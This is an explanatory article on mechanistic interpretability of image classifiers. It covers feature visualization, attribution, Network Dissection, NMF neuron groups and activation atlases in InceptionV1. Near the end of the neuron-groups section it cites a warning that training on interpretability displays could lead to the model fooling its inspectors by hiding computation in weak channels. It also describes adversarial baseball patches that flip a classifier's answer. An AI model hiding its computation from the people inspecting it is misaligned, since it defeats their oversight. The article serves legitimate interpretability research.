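# Decomposing neural networks into interpretable parts: activation atlases and circuits in vision models

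## Neurons, directions and feature visualization in an image classifier

Activation atlases and circuits are two ways of describing what happens inside a neural network that classifies images. An activation atlas is a two-dimensional map of the patterns of activity that many images produce in a network. A circuit is a small group of detectors, and the weighted connections between them, whose computation a person can follow. Researchers introduced the atlas in 2019 and set out the circuits program in 2020. Both belong to the field now called mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behavior by the workings of its parts. Both depend on older tools and on one particular network.

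Researchers take neural networks apart because nobody writes their rules. Training sets millions of numerical weights automatically. Tests then measure how often the network is right, but they show only what it does on the images tried, not why. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) points out that two networks can both perform well while differing in their sensitivity to shapes, textures or disturbances of the image.

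### One image through InceptionV1

Most of the early work used InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* and entered it in that year's ImageNet competition. The task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, some very similar (Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are separate classes). InceptionV1 won the classification contest with a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet, the 2012 winner. It has 22 layers with learned weights and around 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a determined group to look at every one.

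Suppose the input is a photograph of a Labrador. It enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The first layer slides 64 small detectors across this grid, each covering a window of 7 by 7 pixels. At every stop a detector multiplies the values in its window by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative:

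activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The sliding operation is a convolution, and the cut-off at zero is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A detector of this kind is a neuron, also called a channel or unit. A neuron applies the same weights at every position, so one that responds to a vertical edge will do so anywhere in the picture.

After two more convolutions and some pooling steps, which keep only the largest value in each small neighborhood, the data passes through nine larger blocks, called mixed3a to mixed5b in the interpretability literature. Each block runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions and a pooling branch in parallel, then stacks their outputs. In mixed3a, the four branches produce 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, 256 in total. The grid gets coarser with depth, and the number of channels grows.

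| Layer | Grid of positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, 4b, 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

The output of a layer is a block of numbers with two axes for position and one for channel. At mixed4c the Labrador photograph yields 196 positions, with 512 numbers at each, one per neuron. The 512 numbers at a position are its activation vector. After mixed5b the network averages each channel over its 49 positions and multiplies the 1,024 averages by a last set of weights. This gives 1,000 scores, called logits, one per class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

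Later layers generally respond to more specific features. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes textures and simple patterns at mixed3b, things like eyes, leaves and water at mixed4c, and patterns close to whole classes at mixed5b.

An activation vector can be treated as a point in space. Activation space at mixed4c has 512 axes, one for each neuron, and every patch of every photograph is a point in it. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons. The dot product h · v, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, measures how strongly a patch with activation vector h activates a direction v. A single neuron is the special case in which v has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. Researchers disagreed early on about whether single neurons deserve special attention, but they first needed a way to find out what a neuron or direction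 responds to.

### Making an image for a neuron

One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to construct an image that activates it. This method, called feature visualization, dates from work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. It uses the same calculus that trains the network, but holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

The procedure starts from random noise. The researcher runs the noise through the network, reads off the activation of the chosen neuron, and computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose. A small step along the gradient changes the image so that the neuron fires a little more. Then the cycle repeats. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, wrote one cycle as

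x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

where x is the image, a the activation, η the step size, and r an operation that nudges the image back towards something natural-looking.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) list several quantities to maximize in *Feature Visualization*, the article that gave the method its standard form. The narrowest is a neuron's activation at one position. They usually used the channel objective, which sums the same neuron's activation over all positions. Maximizing the sum of squares over a whole layer gives the DeepDream images that became popular in 2015, and for a direction one can maximize its dot product with the activations. For an output class, they found it better to maximize the logit than the probability. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to make "Labrador" probable is to suppress the other 999 classes, which need not put a Labrador in the picture, though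 they allowed that the softmax may instead be harder to optimize through.

Without the operation r, the search still raises the activation, but it fills the image with high-frequency patterns that mean nothing to a person. These patterns appear to be closely related to adversarial examples, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found by a similar search in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made changes to assorted photographs that were too slight to notice but caused AlexNet to classify them as ostriches.

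Researchers only partly understand why the noise is so fine-grained. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert attribute much of it to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, since both leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient when it passes back through them. Yosinski and colleagues offered another hypothesis, which they called tentative. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge detectors tuned to the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, and the five tuned to the highest had an average of 5.4. A second-layer neuron that uses both kinds would need larger weights on the high-frequency detectors to compensate for their weaker signals. The gradient travels back through those same weights, so it would favor fine detail.

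### Keeping the noise out

Researchers tried four broad remedies, and each has a price.

Frequency penalties reduce the noise directly, either by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels or by blurring the image every few steps. This also removes real edges, because they too are sharp differences between neighboring pixels. Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with a steady shrinking of all pixel values and a rule that sets unimportant pixels to zero. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four that gave recognizable images in different styles, which suggests that getting good images took a lot of manual work.

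Another remedy is to jitter, rotate and rescale the image at random before each optimization step. This favors patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes, such as a curve or an ear, over patterns that depend on the exact position of every pixel.

Learned priors go much further by using a second network, trained on real photographs, to restrict the search to realistic pictures. They produce the best-looking results, but if a dog's ear appears, it is hard to know whether it came from the classifier's neuron or the second network.

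The remedy that made the largest difference in 2017 was a change of coordinates. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light to fine stripes, and a Fourier transform converts between the two descriptions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert adjusted the waves instead of the pixels, after scaling them so that all frequencies carry equal energy:

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

Here z holds the adjustable wave coefficients, w boosts the low frequencies, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. They also removed the correlation between color channels. The objective and its peaks stay the same, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, so broad shapes form before fine texture. They could not determine whether this only speeds up the optimization or also leads it to different peaks. Their standard recipe ran for 2,560 steps in the new coordinates, with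 random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5 percent.

The recipe worked well on its original network, but Fel, Boissin and colleagues showed in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that it fails on newer architectures, however many transformations are added. They visualized all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer and found far more high-frequency energy in the results than in real photographs. To correct this, they treated the image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). They held each magnitude at its ImageNet average and optimized only the phases. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so the optimization can still change what matters most to a viewer. This version remains in use, for example in *Zero-Shot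 Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025). *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) repeats the concern that hand-designed regularizers may introduce biases from outside the network.

### Dataset examples, and more than one picture

A much simpler way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run a large collection of real photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most, which are called dataset examples. One can also inspect the photographs that activate it moderately or hardly at all.

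Dataset examples show only what correlates with a neuron's firing. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on grass, it may be responding to the dog, the grass or the texture of the fur. Feature visualization avoids this problem. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that launched the circuits program, describes the link as causal, since everything in the finished image is there because it made the neuron fire more. Dataset examples then test whether the neuron behaves as expected on real photographs and whether something else also makes it fire. Feature visualization shows that the pattern is sufficient to excite the neuron, but not that the neuron usually fires for that reason, and later experiments found that the images can mislead.

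Either method can miss things when it shows only the images that activate a channel most strongly. Yosinski and colleagues studied a channel in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer for which the top nine photographs were all dog faces. When they ran other pictures through the network, the channel also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. Only the optimized images had hinted at this response.

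An optimized image has a similar problem, because each optimization run ends at a single local maximum. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images at once and added a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each image, they computed a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels fires together, summed over positions. The matrix ignores where things are, so it captures something like style. The diversity term is the negative of the similarity between the images' matrices.

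Adding a diversity term can change how a neuron is interpreted, as it did for neuron 143 in mixed4a. A single optimized image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one curved upward, but all of them had fur. The dataset examples fit this interpretation, and included a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. The term can also add irrelevant objects, such as stray eyes, because it pushes the images to differ.

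### Attribution by linear approximation

Attribution methods estimate whether a neuron mattered for a given answer, which can't be determined just from knowing what the neuron responds to. Most of the early work on InceptionV1 used the simplest method, which multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation.

In an invented example, a floppy-ear neuron has activation 4, and the logit for "Labrador" rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in that activation. The neuron's attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. A pointed-ear neuron has activation 3 and a gradient of −0.4, so its attribution is −1.2. Together they contribute an estimated 0.8 to the logit. This sum is the dot product of the activation vector (4, 3) with the gradient (0.5, −0.4), and the same calculation gives the attribution of any direction or of a whole position in the grid.

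At mixed5b the estimate is exact, because only an average and a weighted sum lie between that layer and the logits. For earlier layers, which are also followed by ReLUs and pooling, it can be badly wrong, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change in activation and removing a neuron can be a large change. Suppose the logit is 2 × max(0, a + b − 5), where two neurons have activations a = 4 and b = 3. The logit is then 4. Both gradients are 2, so the attributions are 8 and 6, but switching off either neuron lowers the logit by only 4.

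People accept the gradient's error because measuring each pixel's contribution directly is slow. Yosinski and colleagues would have had to blank out every pixel of a 227 by 227 image in turn, which takes over 51,000 runs of the network, so they used the gradient instead. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which applied the method to hidden layers, acknowledges that no approach to attribution is clearly right and treats this one as a replaceable component. Max pooling also made the gradients so noisy that the calculation had to spread them over all the inputs in each neighborhood, in proportion to their activations.

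### Are single neurons special?

All these tools work equally well on a neuron and on an arbitrary direction. Szegedy and colleagues argued in a 2013 paper that the difference does not matter. They picked the held-out images that most strongly activated a single neuron, then did the same for a random direction. On handwritten digits, a neuron's top images might share a diagonal stroke, while a random direction's might share a loop at the lower left. Both kinds of selection also looked coherent on AlexNet. They concluded that "it is the space, rather than the individual units" that carries the meaning. If so, individual neurons are an arbitrary choice of directions for studying a network.

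The earlier evidence was a few rows of pictures judged by eye. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead scored how closely each neuron matched a labeled concept. They assembled a set of images labeled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts: colors, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They then compared those regions with the regions labeled for each concept, dividing the area of overlap by the total area covered by either. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts its neurons detected.

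"Network Dissection" compared neurons with random directions by randomly rotating the activation space of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. This gives 256 new axes, each a mixture of all the old ones. No information is lost, since the next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's answers stay the same. The new axes matched 80 percent fewer concepts than the neurons did, and smaller rotations caused proportionately smaller drops. If meaning belonged to the space as a whole, the new axes should have matched about as many concepts as the neurons.

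*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, repeated the rotation ten times on each of two further networks and found a drop in both. It also suggests why the earlier paper got a different result. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a mixed direction looked as consistent as those for a neuron, and the gap appeared only in the score over the whole dataset, so looking at the top few images is too easy a test.

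The score's threshold is lenient, so two equally large regions that share a tenth of their pixels would pass. However, Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks held up under other thresholds. The method also cannot match a neuron to a concept missing from its list. Human raters accepted its labels for 71 percent of the interpretable neurons in AlexNet's fifth layer but only 37 percent in the first, where they accepted descriptions written by people for 82 percent. These limits affect the count of interpretable neurons more than the comparison between neurons and rotated axes, since both were scored with the same list and threshold.

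*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses InceptionV1 because its neurons seem unusually meaningful. But in Zhou and colleagues' count, which covered the last convolutional layer, InceptionV1 came fourth of five architectures, ahead of only AlexNet. The count used a fixed list of concepts, so it may well have missed some that a patient observer would recognize. It is also possible that InceptionV1's neurons seemed more meaningful because the observers had spent the most time with that network.

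Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found something in between the two positions: random directions often looked interpretable, though less often than neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) attributes this to the ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neuron axes different from other directions. This makes training more likely to align features with those axes, but does not guarantee it. Bau and colleagues compared neurons only with random directions, so well-chosen directions could still be more interpretable than either. Some results already hinted that such directions exist. Adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic, and one neuron in mixed4e responded to cats, foxes and cars, which makes it a poor candidate for a basic unit. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they had "almost no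 clue" how to find the meaningful directions.

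## Taking apart the classification of a single photograph

Four months after writing that they had almost no clue how to find meaningful directions, the same three researchers and four colleagues took on a narrower problem in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (March 2018). The article combines feature visualization with attribution to try to explain how InceptionV1 classifies a single picture. Its main example is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, which the network classifies as "Labrador retriever".

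### Slicing the cube

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues treat a layer's activity for one photograph as a cube, with two axes for position and one for channel. At layer mixed4d, the cube measures 14 by 14 by 528, so it holds 103,488 activations.

The smallest slice is a single cell, which holds the value of one detector at one position. The article calls a cell a "neuron" and a detector across all positions a "channel". Looking at every cell separately loses no information, but a hundred thousand cells are too many for a person to read. A slice by position, called the activation vector, takes all 528 values at one point. It covers everything the network detected in that patch, but mixes ear, fur and background together. A slice by channel is a 14 by 14 map of where one detector fired, and it leaves out what the other 527 detected in the same places.

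Raw activations mean little even to an expert. In the announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan contrast "neuron 538 fired a little bit" with "the floppy ear detector fired". To produce the second kind of description, the team built semantic dictionaries, which pair each activation with the feature visualization of its neuron and sort the pairs by strength. In the article's figures, as reproduced in Koop's (2021) lecture slides *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, the list for one position in layer mixed4d begins with activations of 886, 599, 328 and 303.

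The entries are pictures because labeling them with words would lose information. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. Other features may have no everyday name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

A whole activation vector is also a direction, so it can be pictured too. The team made a picture for each of the 196 positions, arranged the pictures in a grid, and scaled each one by the size of its vector to show where the network had responded strongly. Some of the grid's smoothness comes from the method, however. In *Activation Grids*, a notebook for Lucid, the software library released with the article, pictures optimized separately were incoherent, with some dog snouts facing left and others right. The improved code builds the pictures for similar vectors partly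 from shared components.

### From detectors to the answer

Researchers usually display attribution as a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most affected the classification. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues objected that a pixel means little apart from its neighbors and that the map covers only one class at a time. They applied attribution to the hidden layers instead, where they could estimate the effect of a floppy ear rather than that of its pixels.

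Spatial attribution estimates how much each position contributed to each of the 1,000 logits, and the results are compressed into colors. The same method, applied between hidden layers, traces which earlier positions contributed to a later one. In the later layers, the ears, the dog's snout and the cat's head mostly supported the expected classes. But at mixed4d the lower part of the snout also supported "tennis ball" and "Granny Smith apple", perhaps because many of the training photographs show dogs with balls in their mouths.

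Channel attribution adds up a detector's contributions over all positions. The article's opening figure, again as Koop reproduced it, compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat" and picks the three channels that most favor each:

| Channel | Effect on "Labrador retriever" | Effect on "tiger cat" | Net evidence for the favored class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 1.22 | −0.40 | 1.63 |
| Dog 2 | 1.24 | −0.27 | 1.51 |
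| Dog 3 | 1.32 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| Cat 1 | −0.70 | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| Cat 2 | −1.24 | 0.30 | 1.54 |
| Cat 3 | −0.43 | 1.29 | 1.72 |

Net evidence is the effect on the favored class minus the effect on the other. Several of the dog channels detect floppy ears, while pointed ears are evidence for the cat. Most of the second cat channel's net evidence comes from lowering the Labrador's score, so a list of the channels that raise "tiger cat" would understate its effect.

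The six channels are a small part of the explanation, since mixed4d has 522 others. Going through the many channels with slight effects would take a person hours. Summing each channel's effect over positions also hides whether a floppy-ear detector fired on the puppy or elsewhere in the photograph.

### Neuron groups

Many channels and positions are active together, so the team looked for larger units that combine the two. They used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a table of numbers as the product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries.

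The first step flattens the cube. Each of the 196 positions becomes a row and each of the 528 channels a column, giving a matrix A. The factorization then looks for matrices H and W such that

A ≈ HW, with every entry of H and W at least zero,

and makes the sum of the squared errors as small as it can. With six groups, H has 196 rows and 6 columns, and W has 6 rows and 528 columns. Each row of W lists how strongly the 528 channels take part in a group. It is a direction in activation space, so feature visualization can make a picture for it. The matching column of H gives the group's strength at every position, and folding it back into a 14 by 14 grid produces a heat map.

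The original matrix has 196 × 528 = 103,488 entries. The two factors together have 196 × 6 + 6 × 528 = 4,344, about 4% as many. A viewer sees only six pictures and six heat maps.

An invented example with four positions, three channels and two groups shows how the pieces fit. The first three columns of numbers are A and the last two are H:

| Position | Floppy ear | Pointed ear | Fur | Dog group | Cat group |
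|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cat's head | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Where the animals touch | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows of W are (2, 0, 1) for the dog group and (0, 3, 1) for the cat group. The fur channel belongs to both groups. Where the animals touch, both groups have strength 1, and adding their rows gives (2, 3, 2), as in the table. The factors contain 14 numbers and the original matrix contains 12, so factoring reduces the count only for larger matrices.

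NMF doesn't allow negative numbers, which suits InceptionV1 because its ReLUs never output any. It also means that groups can only add to each other. In principal component analysis, the standard alternative, large positive and negative parts may cancel, which makes a single component hard to interpret. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose NMF because its groups seemed to them more independent and meaningful, even though its description is less efficient. Zhang and colleagues later got more interpretable concepts from NMF than from principal components or k-means clustering, according to the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022).

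Computing the factors is harder than checking them. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, explains that finding the best pair is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Nearly all algorithms start with a guess and alternate, improving H while W stays fixed and then W while H stays fixed. One common update is

H ← H ∘ (AWᵀ) / (HWWᵀ)

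where ∘ and the division work entry by entry. An entry grows if raising it would reduce the error, shrinks if lowering it would, and never becomes negative. The error falls, but the procedure may stop short of the best answer.

The best factorization may not be unique either. Gillis gives a small matrix that can be read as the activations of three channels at four positions: (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). One exact factorization uses three groups of two channels each, and another uses three groups of one channel each. The activations alone therefore do not determine which channels belong together, and clear pictures of the groups do not prove that the network uses them as units.

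The researcher also chooses the number of groups. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk, 2018) applied NMF to photographs of a gymnast. With one group, the result covered most of her body. With two, it separated her midsection from her limbs, with three it separated her arms from her legs, and with four it added a group for the beam. All four are reasonable descriptions at different levels of detail.

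### What the groups do to the answer

To estimate a group's effect on a class, the code in Lucid multiplies its heat map by its channel weights, which gives the group's share of the cube, and then computes the attribution of that share. For the puppy and kitten, with the groups in order from left to right in the image, it printed these values:

| Group | "Labrador retriever" | "Tiger cat" |
|---|---|---|
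| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 |

Two groups on the left supply nearly all the support for the Labrador, and the two on the right count against it and for the cat. Altogether, the groups add about 4.4 to the Labrador's score and take 0.2 from the cat's. This explanation is far shorter than a list of 528 channel values, and it still shows where each group is in the photograph.

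These groups summarize the activations, so a pattern that fires strongly can get its own group even if it hardly affects the answer. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues noted that one could factorize the gradients or the attributions instead. Later results favor attributions. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found that, in a network that plays the video game CoinRun, attributions usually gave more relevant groups when only a few were wanted. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the image classifier ResNet-50, using a sparse autoencoder in place of NMF. Eliminating the network's recognition of a class took the removal of fewer channels when they were chosen by contribution than when they were chosen by activation.

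The 2018 team also tried to make the groups in one layer combine to form the groups in a later layer, with eight groups at mixed4a and six at mixed4d. Before factorizing, they split each activation according to its attribution to the later groups, but they were not confident that this was the best method.

### Why the groups hold for one image only

Both factors come from a single photograph. The rows of W are the six directions that best rebuild this puppy and kitten, and the calculation does not fit them to other images, such as one of a ship. Another photograph needs a new factorization, and its first group need not correspond to the first group here. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that directions with a global meaning would be better for comparing images or models.

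NMF itself does not impose this limit. Collins and colleagues stacked the flattened cubes of several photographs into one tall matrix, so that they all shared the same W, and found matching parts of monuments in a set of only five pictures. *CRAFT* (2022) learns W from many image crops and then keeps it fixed, so a new image needs only its own H. Because a few shared directions must then represent many pictures, they generally fit each one less closely. Sparse autoencoders later reduced this problem by using much larger dictionaries.

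### Whether to trust the display

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues raised two doubts about their own method. One is that a neuron may not mean the same thing in every image, or that its visualization may misrepresent it. Either problem would make every display built on the semantic dictionary misleading. In response, they said they had checked many InceptionV1 neurons using visualizations free of learned priors, dataset examples across a range of activations, and diverse visualizations. They conceded that mixed neurons, like the one for cats and cars, are an exception, and suggested that an interface could show several pictures for these or use directions other than the neurons. They also argued that a detector can be useful even if it is imperfect.

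That reply depends on a network whose neurons they considered unusually meaningful. When Hilton and colleagues applied feature visualization to the CoinRun network, they got only featureless clouds of color beyond the first layer, and had to use patches of real game images as icons.

The other doubt is that when neurons interact, the attribution each one gets can depend on the order in which one switches them on, which the article calls path-dependence. In the earlier example, the logit equals 2 × max(0, a + b − 5), with a = 4 and b = 3. Switching on a first leaves the logit at 0, and switching on b then raises it to 4, so b gets all the credit. If b is switched on first, a gets all the credit instead.

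The team answered that the mapping between adjacent layers is essentially linear, so the problem hardly arises there. For layers further apart, they said that in their experience attribution from high-level features to the output had been much more consistent than attribution to the input. The first answer is weaker than it looks for this network. In the design by Szegedy and colleagues, most paths from one mixed block to the next run through two convolutions, each followed by a ReLU, and the diagram of neuron groups skips from mixed4a to mixed4d. The second answer may be right, but the article includes no measurement to support it.

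Hilton, Olah and colleagues switched to integrated gradients, which raises all activations together from zero to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way. In the example, the gradient is zero for the first five-sevenths of the path and 2 for the rest, so a gets 4 × 2 × 2/7 ≈ 2.3 and b gets about 1.7. These add up to the true total of 4, whereas activation times gradient gave 8 and 6. The split still depends on the choice of a straight path. Some of their results also remained odd, with a dangerous buzzsaw counting as favorable at one position and unfavorable at the next.

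They also edited the network's weights to remove the direction for buzzsaws, a test that the 2018 article lacks. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while other failures hardly changed. The direction therefore did what the display indicated, but it was only part of the mechanism, because making the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network raised those failures to 32.20 percent.

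Reliability matters more if people use such displays to train networks as well as inspect them. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suggested that people could give feedback on how a model reaches its decisions, to teach it to be right for the right reasons. Nearly all their techniques are differentiable, so training could also adjust the weights directly to improve what the interface shows. The researchers warned that this might lead to "the model fooling us". Training could improve the display by moving an unwanted computation into the many weak channels that the display leaves out.

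## The activation atlas: a map of a million activations

Each photograph needs its own neuron groups, so the groups cannot show the full range of patterns that a layer responds to. In March 2019, Carter, Armstrong and three colleagues at Google and OpenAI published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. Four of the five had worked on the puppy-and-kitten article. The new method shows a whole layer at once by putting activation vectors from a million photographs on one map.

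Neurons rarely act alone, so an atlas shows the combinations of neurons that real images activate. A feature visualization of every neuron would also give an overview of a layer, but it would not show these combinations. Carter and colleagues compare individual neurons to the 26 letters of the alphabet. A reader learns more about English from seeing which letters commonly form words than from seeing the letters alone.

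### Building the map

Carter and colleagues ran a million random images from the ImageNet training set through InceptionV1. From each image they kept one activation vector, at a random position away from the edges. For the layer mixed4c, this gives a million points in a 512-dimensional space.

"Activation Atlas" flattens that space with UMAP or t-SNE, two standard methods of dimensionality reduction. Both arrange the points on a plane so that near neighbors in the original space stay together as far as possible. The match cannot be perfect, because 513 points can all be equally far from one another in 512 dimensions, but only three can on a plane.

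UMAP and t-SNE preserve small neighborhoods at the expense of larger distances. According to *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026), the relative positions of clusters in these maps are largely arbitrary, and clusters that are close on the map may be far apart in the original space. Neighborhoods are not fully preserved either. *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) lists stretching, compression, gluing and tearing among the possible distortions, and notes that t-SNE can show clusters that do not exist. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites a theoretical result that any layout in a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighborhoods for almost all inputs.

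Carter and colleagues then drew a grid over the plane. In each cell, they averaged the original 512-number vectors and made a feature visualization of the average. They could also scale each picture by the number of vectors in its cell.

For these pictures they changed the quantity that the optimization maximizes. Let v be a cell's average vector and h the activation vector that the image under construction produces. The usual objective is the dot product h · v. They multiplied it by a power of the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

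(h · v) × cosⁿ(h, v) = (h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Suppose v = (1, 0), so that only the first of two neurons should fire. An image that produces (10, 10) has a dot product of 10, and one that produces (7, 0) has a dot product of 7. The plain objective scores the first image higher, although that image excites both neurons equally. With n = 2, the squared cosine is ½ for the first image and 1 for the second, so the scores become 5 and 7 and the second image ranks higher.

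Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, used the fourth power and kept the cosine term at 0.1 or above. This minimum probably helps at the start, when the image is noise and a tiny cosine would leave almost no gradient to follow. Carter and colleagues also found that whitening the activation space, which rescales it so that activations vary about equally in every direction, can improve the pictures, though they did not fully understand why.

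The team also labeled each cell with the class it supports most. To find that class, they used the attribution method from the 2018 article to estimate each sampled vector's effect on every class, then averaged the estimates over the cell. A vector's effect depends on the rest of its photograph, so the average describes only what a cell tends to support. In early layers, the effects are tiny and the top classes fairly arbitrary, because a texture alone is weak evidence for any class.

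### What the maps showed

The atlas of mixed4c, about halfway through the network, has animal heads at the upper left. They consist of generic mammal parts, such as eyes, fur and noses, more than of particular species. Further down come fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on various kinds of ground. Other areas have little to do with animals:

| What the pictures show | Classes that the area supports |
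|---|---|
| Bare ground and floors | "sandbar", "doormat", "ant" |
| Beaches, lakes and sea | "starfish", "stingray", "lakeside", "hippopotamus" |
| Printed text | "menu", "web site", "book jacket" |
| People | "hammer", "flute", "bow tie", "basketball" |
| Round food and fruit | "lemon", "orange", "fig" |

Many of these classes don't appear in the pictures. The water cells contain no starfish, but water is evidence for the starfish class. ImageNet has very few classes for people, so the cells that show people support classes for things people hold, wear or play. The people in these pictures also have a uniform skin color. Carter and colleagues suspect this reflects the training photographs.

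Atlases of successive layers show the categories separating. Mixed4a has a single vague mammalian area. By mixed4b, animals and people occupy separate areas, with some fruit and other food between them. By mixed4c, the areas have split into narrow peninsulas. For the class "cabbage", the relevant pictures are nonspecific textures at mixed3b, leaves that could belong to any plant at mixed4c, and leaves curled into balls at mixed5b.

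Some concepts merge instead. At mixed4c, sand and water occupy different cells, and both strongly support "sandbar". At mixed5b, a single cell shows the two together. A position in mixed5b covers a larger part of the photograph, so it is more likely to contain both sand and water. However, Carter and colleagues judged the merger from the pictures, and averaging separate sand and water vectors could also produce such a picture.

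They also used the atlas to study how the network recognizes a fireboat. When they faded out every cell that contributes little to that class, the clusters left at mixed4d showed windows, cranes and water. The window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", but the two classes differ in their backgrounds, with buildings for streetcars and water for fireboats.

This recipe is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Attribution is only approximate at mixed4d, and Carter and colleagues say they cherry-picked the examples for brevity. They also did not remove the crane activations to see whether support for "fireboat" fell.

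### Baseballs and sharks

Carter and colleagues did test some other findings from class activation atlases, which keep only the vectors that matter to a chosen class. One filter keeps the vectors that support the class more than any other class. For "snorkel", this leaves ocean, underwater scenes and colorful masks. Another filter keeps every vector with a large effect on the class, which can bring in fish, even if they are better evidence for another class. For these smaller maps, t-SNE usually worked better than UMAP, perhaps because the data were sparser.

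The class atlases contain mostly unsurprising features. Google's announcement of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* shows pointed ears, white snouts and snowy backgrounds for "red fox", and horns and rocky hillsides for "ibex". The atlas for "great white shark" has water and triangular fins, but also something that looks like a baseball.

To find what separates two similar classes, the team plotted activation vectors horizontally by the difference between their attributions to the two classes, and used t-SNE for the vertical axis. In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", the scuba side had a round, shiny, metallic shape that strongly supports "steam locomotive". The team concluded that the network recognizes air tanks partly with its locomotive detectors. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", a single detector seemed to respond to both the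 red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth.

If so, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to classify it as a shark. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

They then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the original class. On average, the patches changed the model's answer to the intended class in about 2 out of 5 images. This rose to about half when the team chose the best of the four corners and the best patch size for each image. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it was doing more than covering up evidence for the original class.

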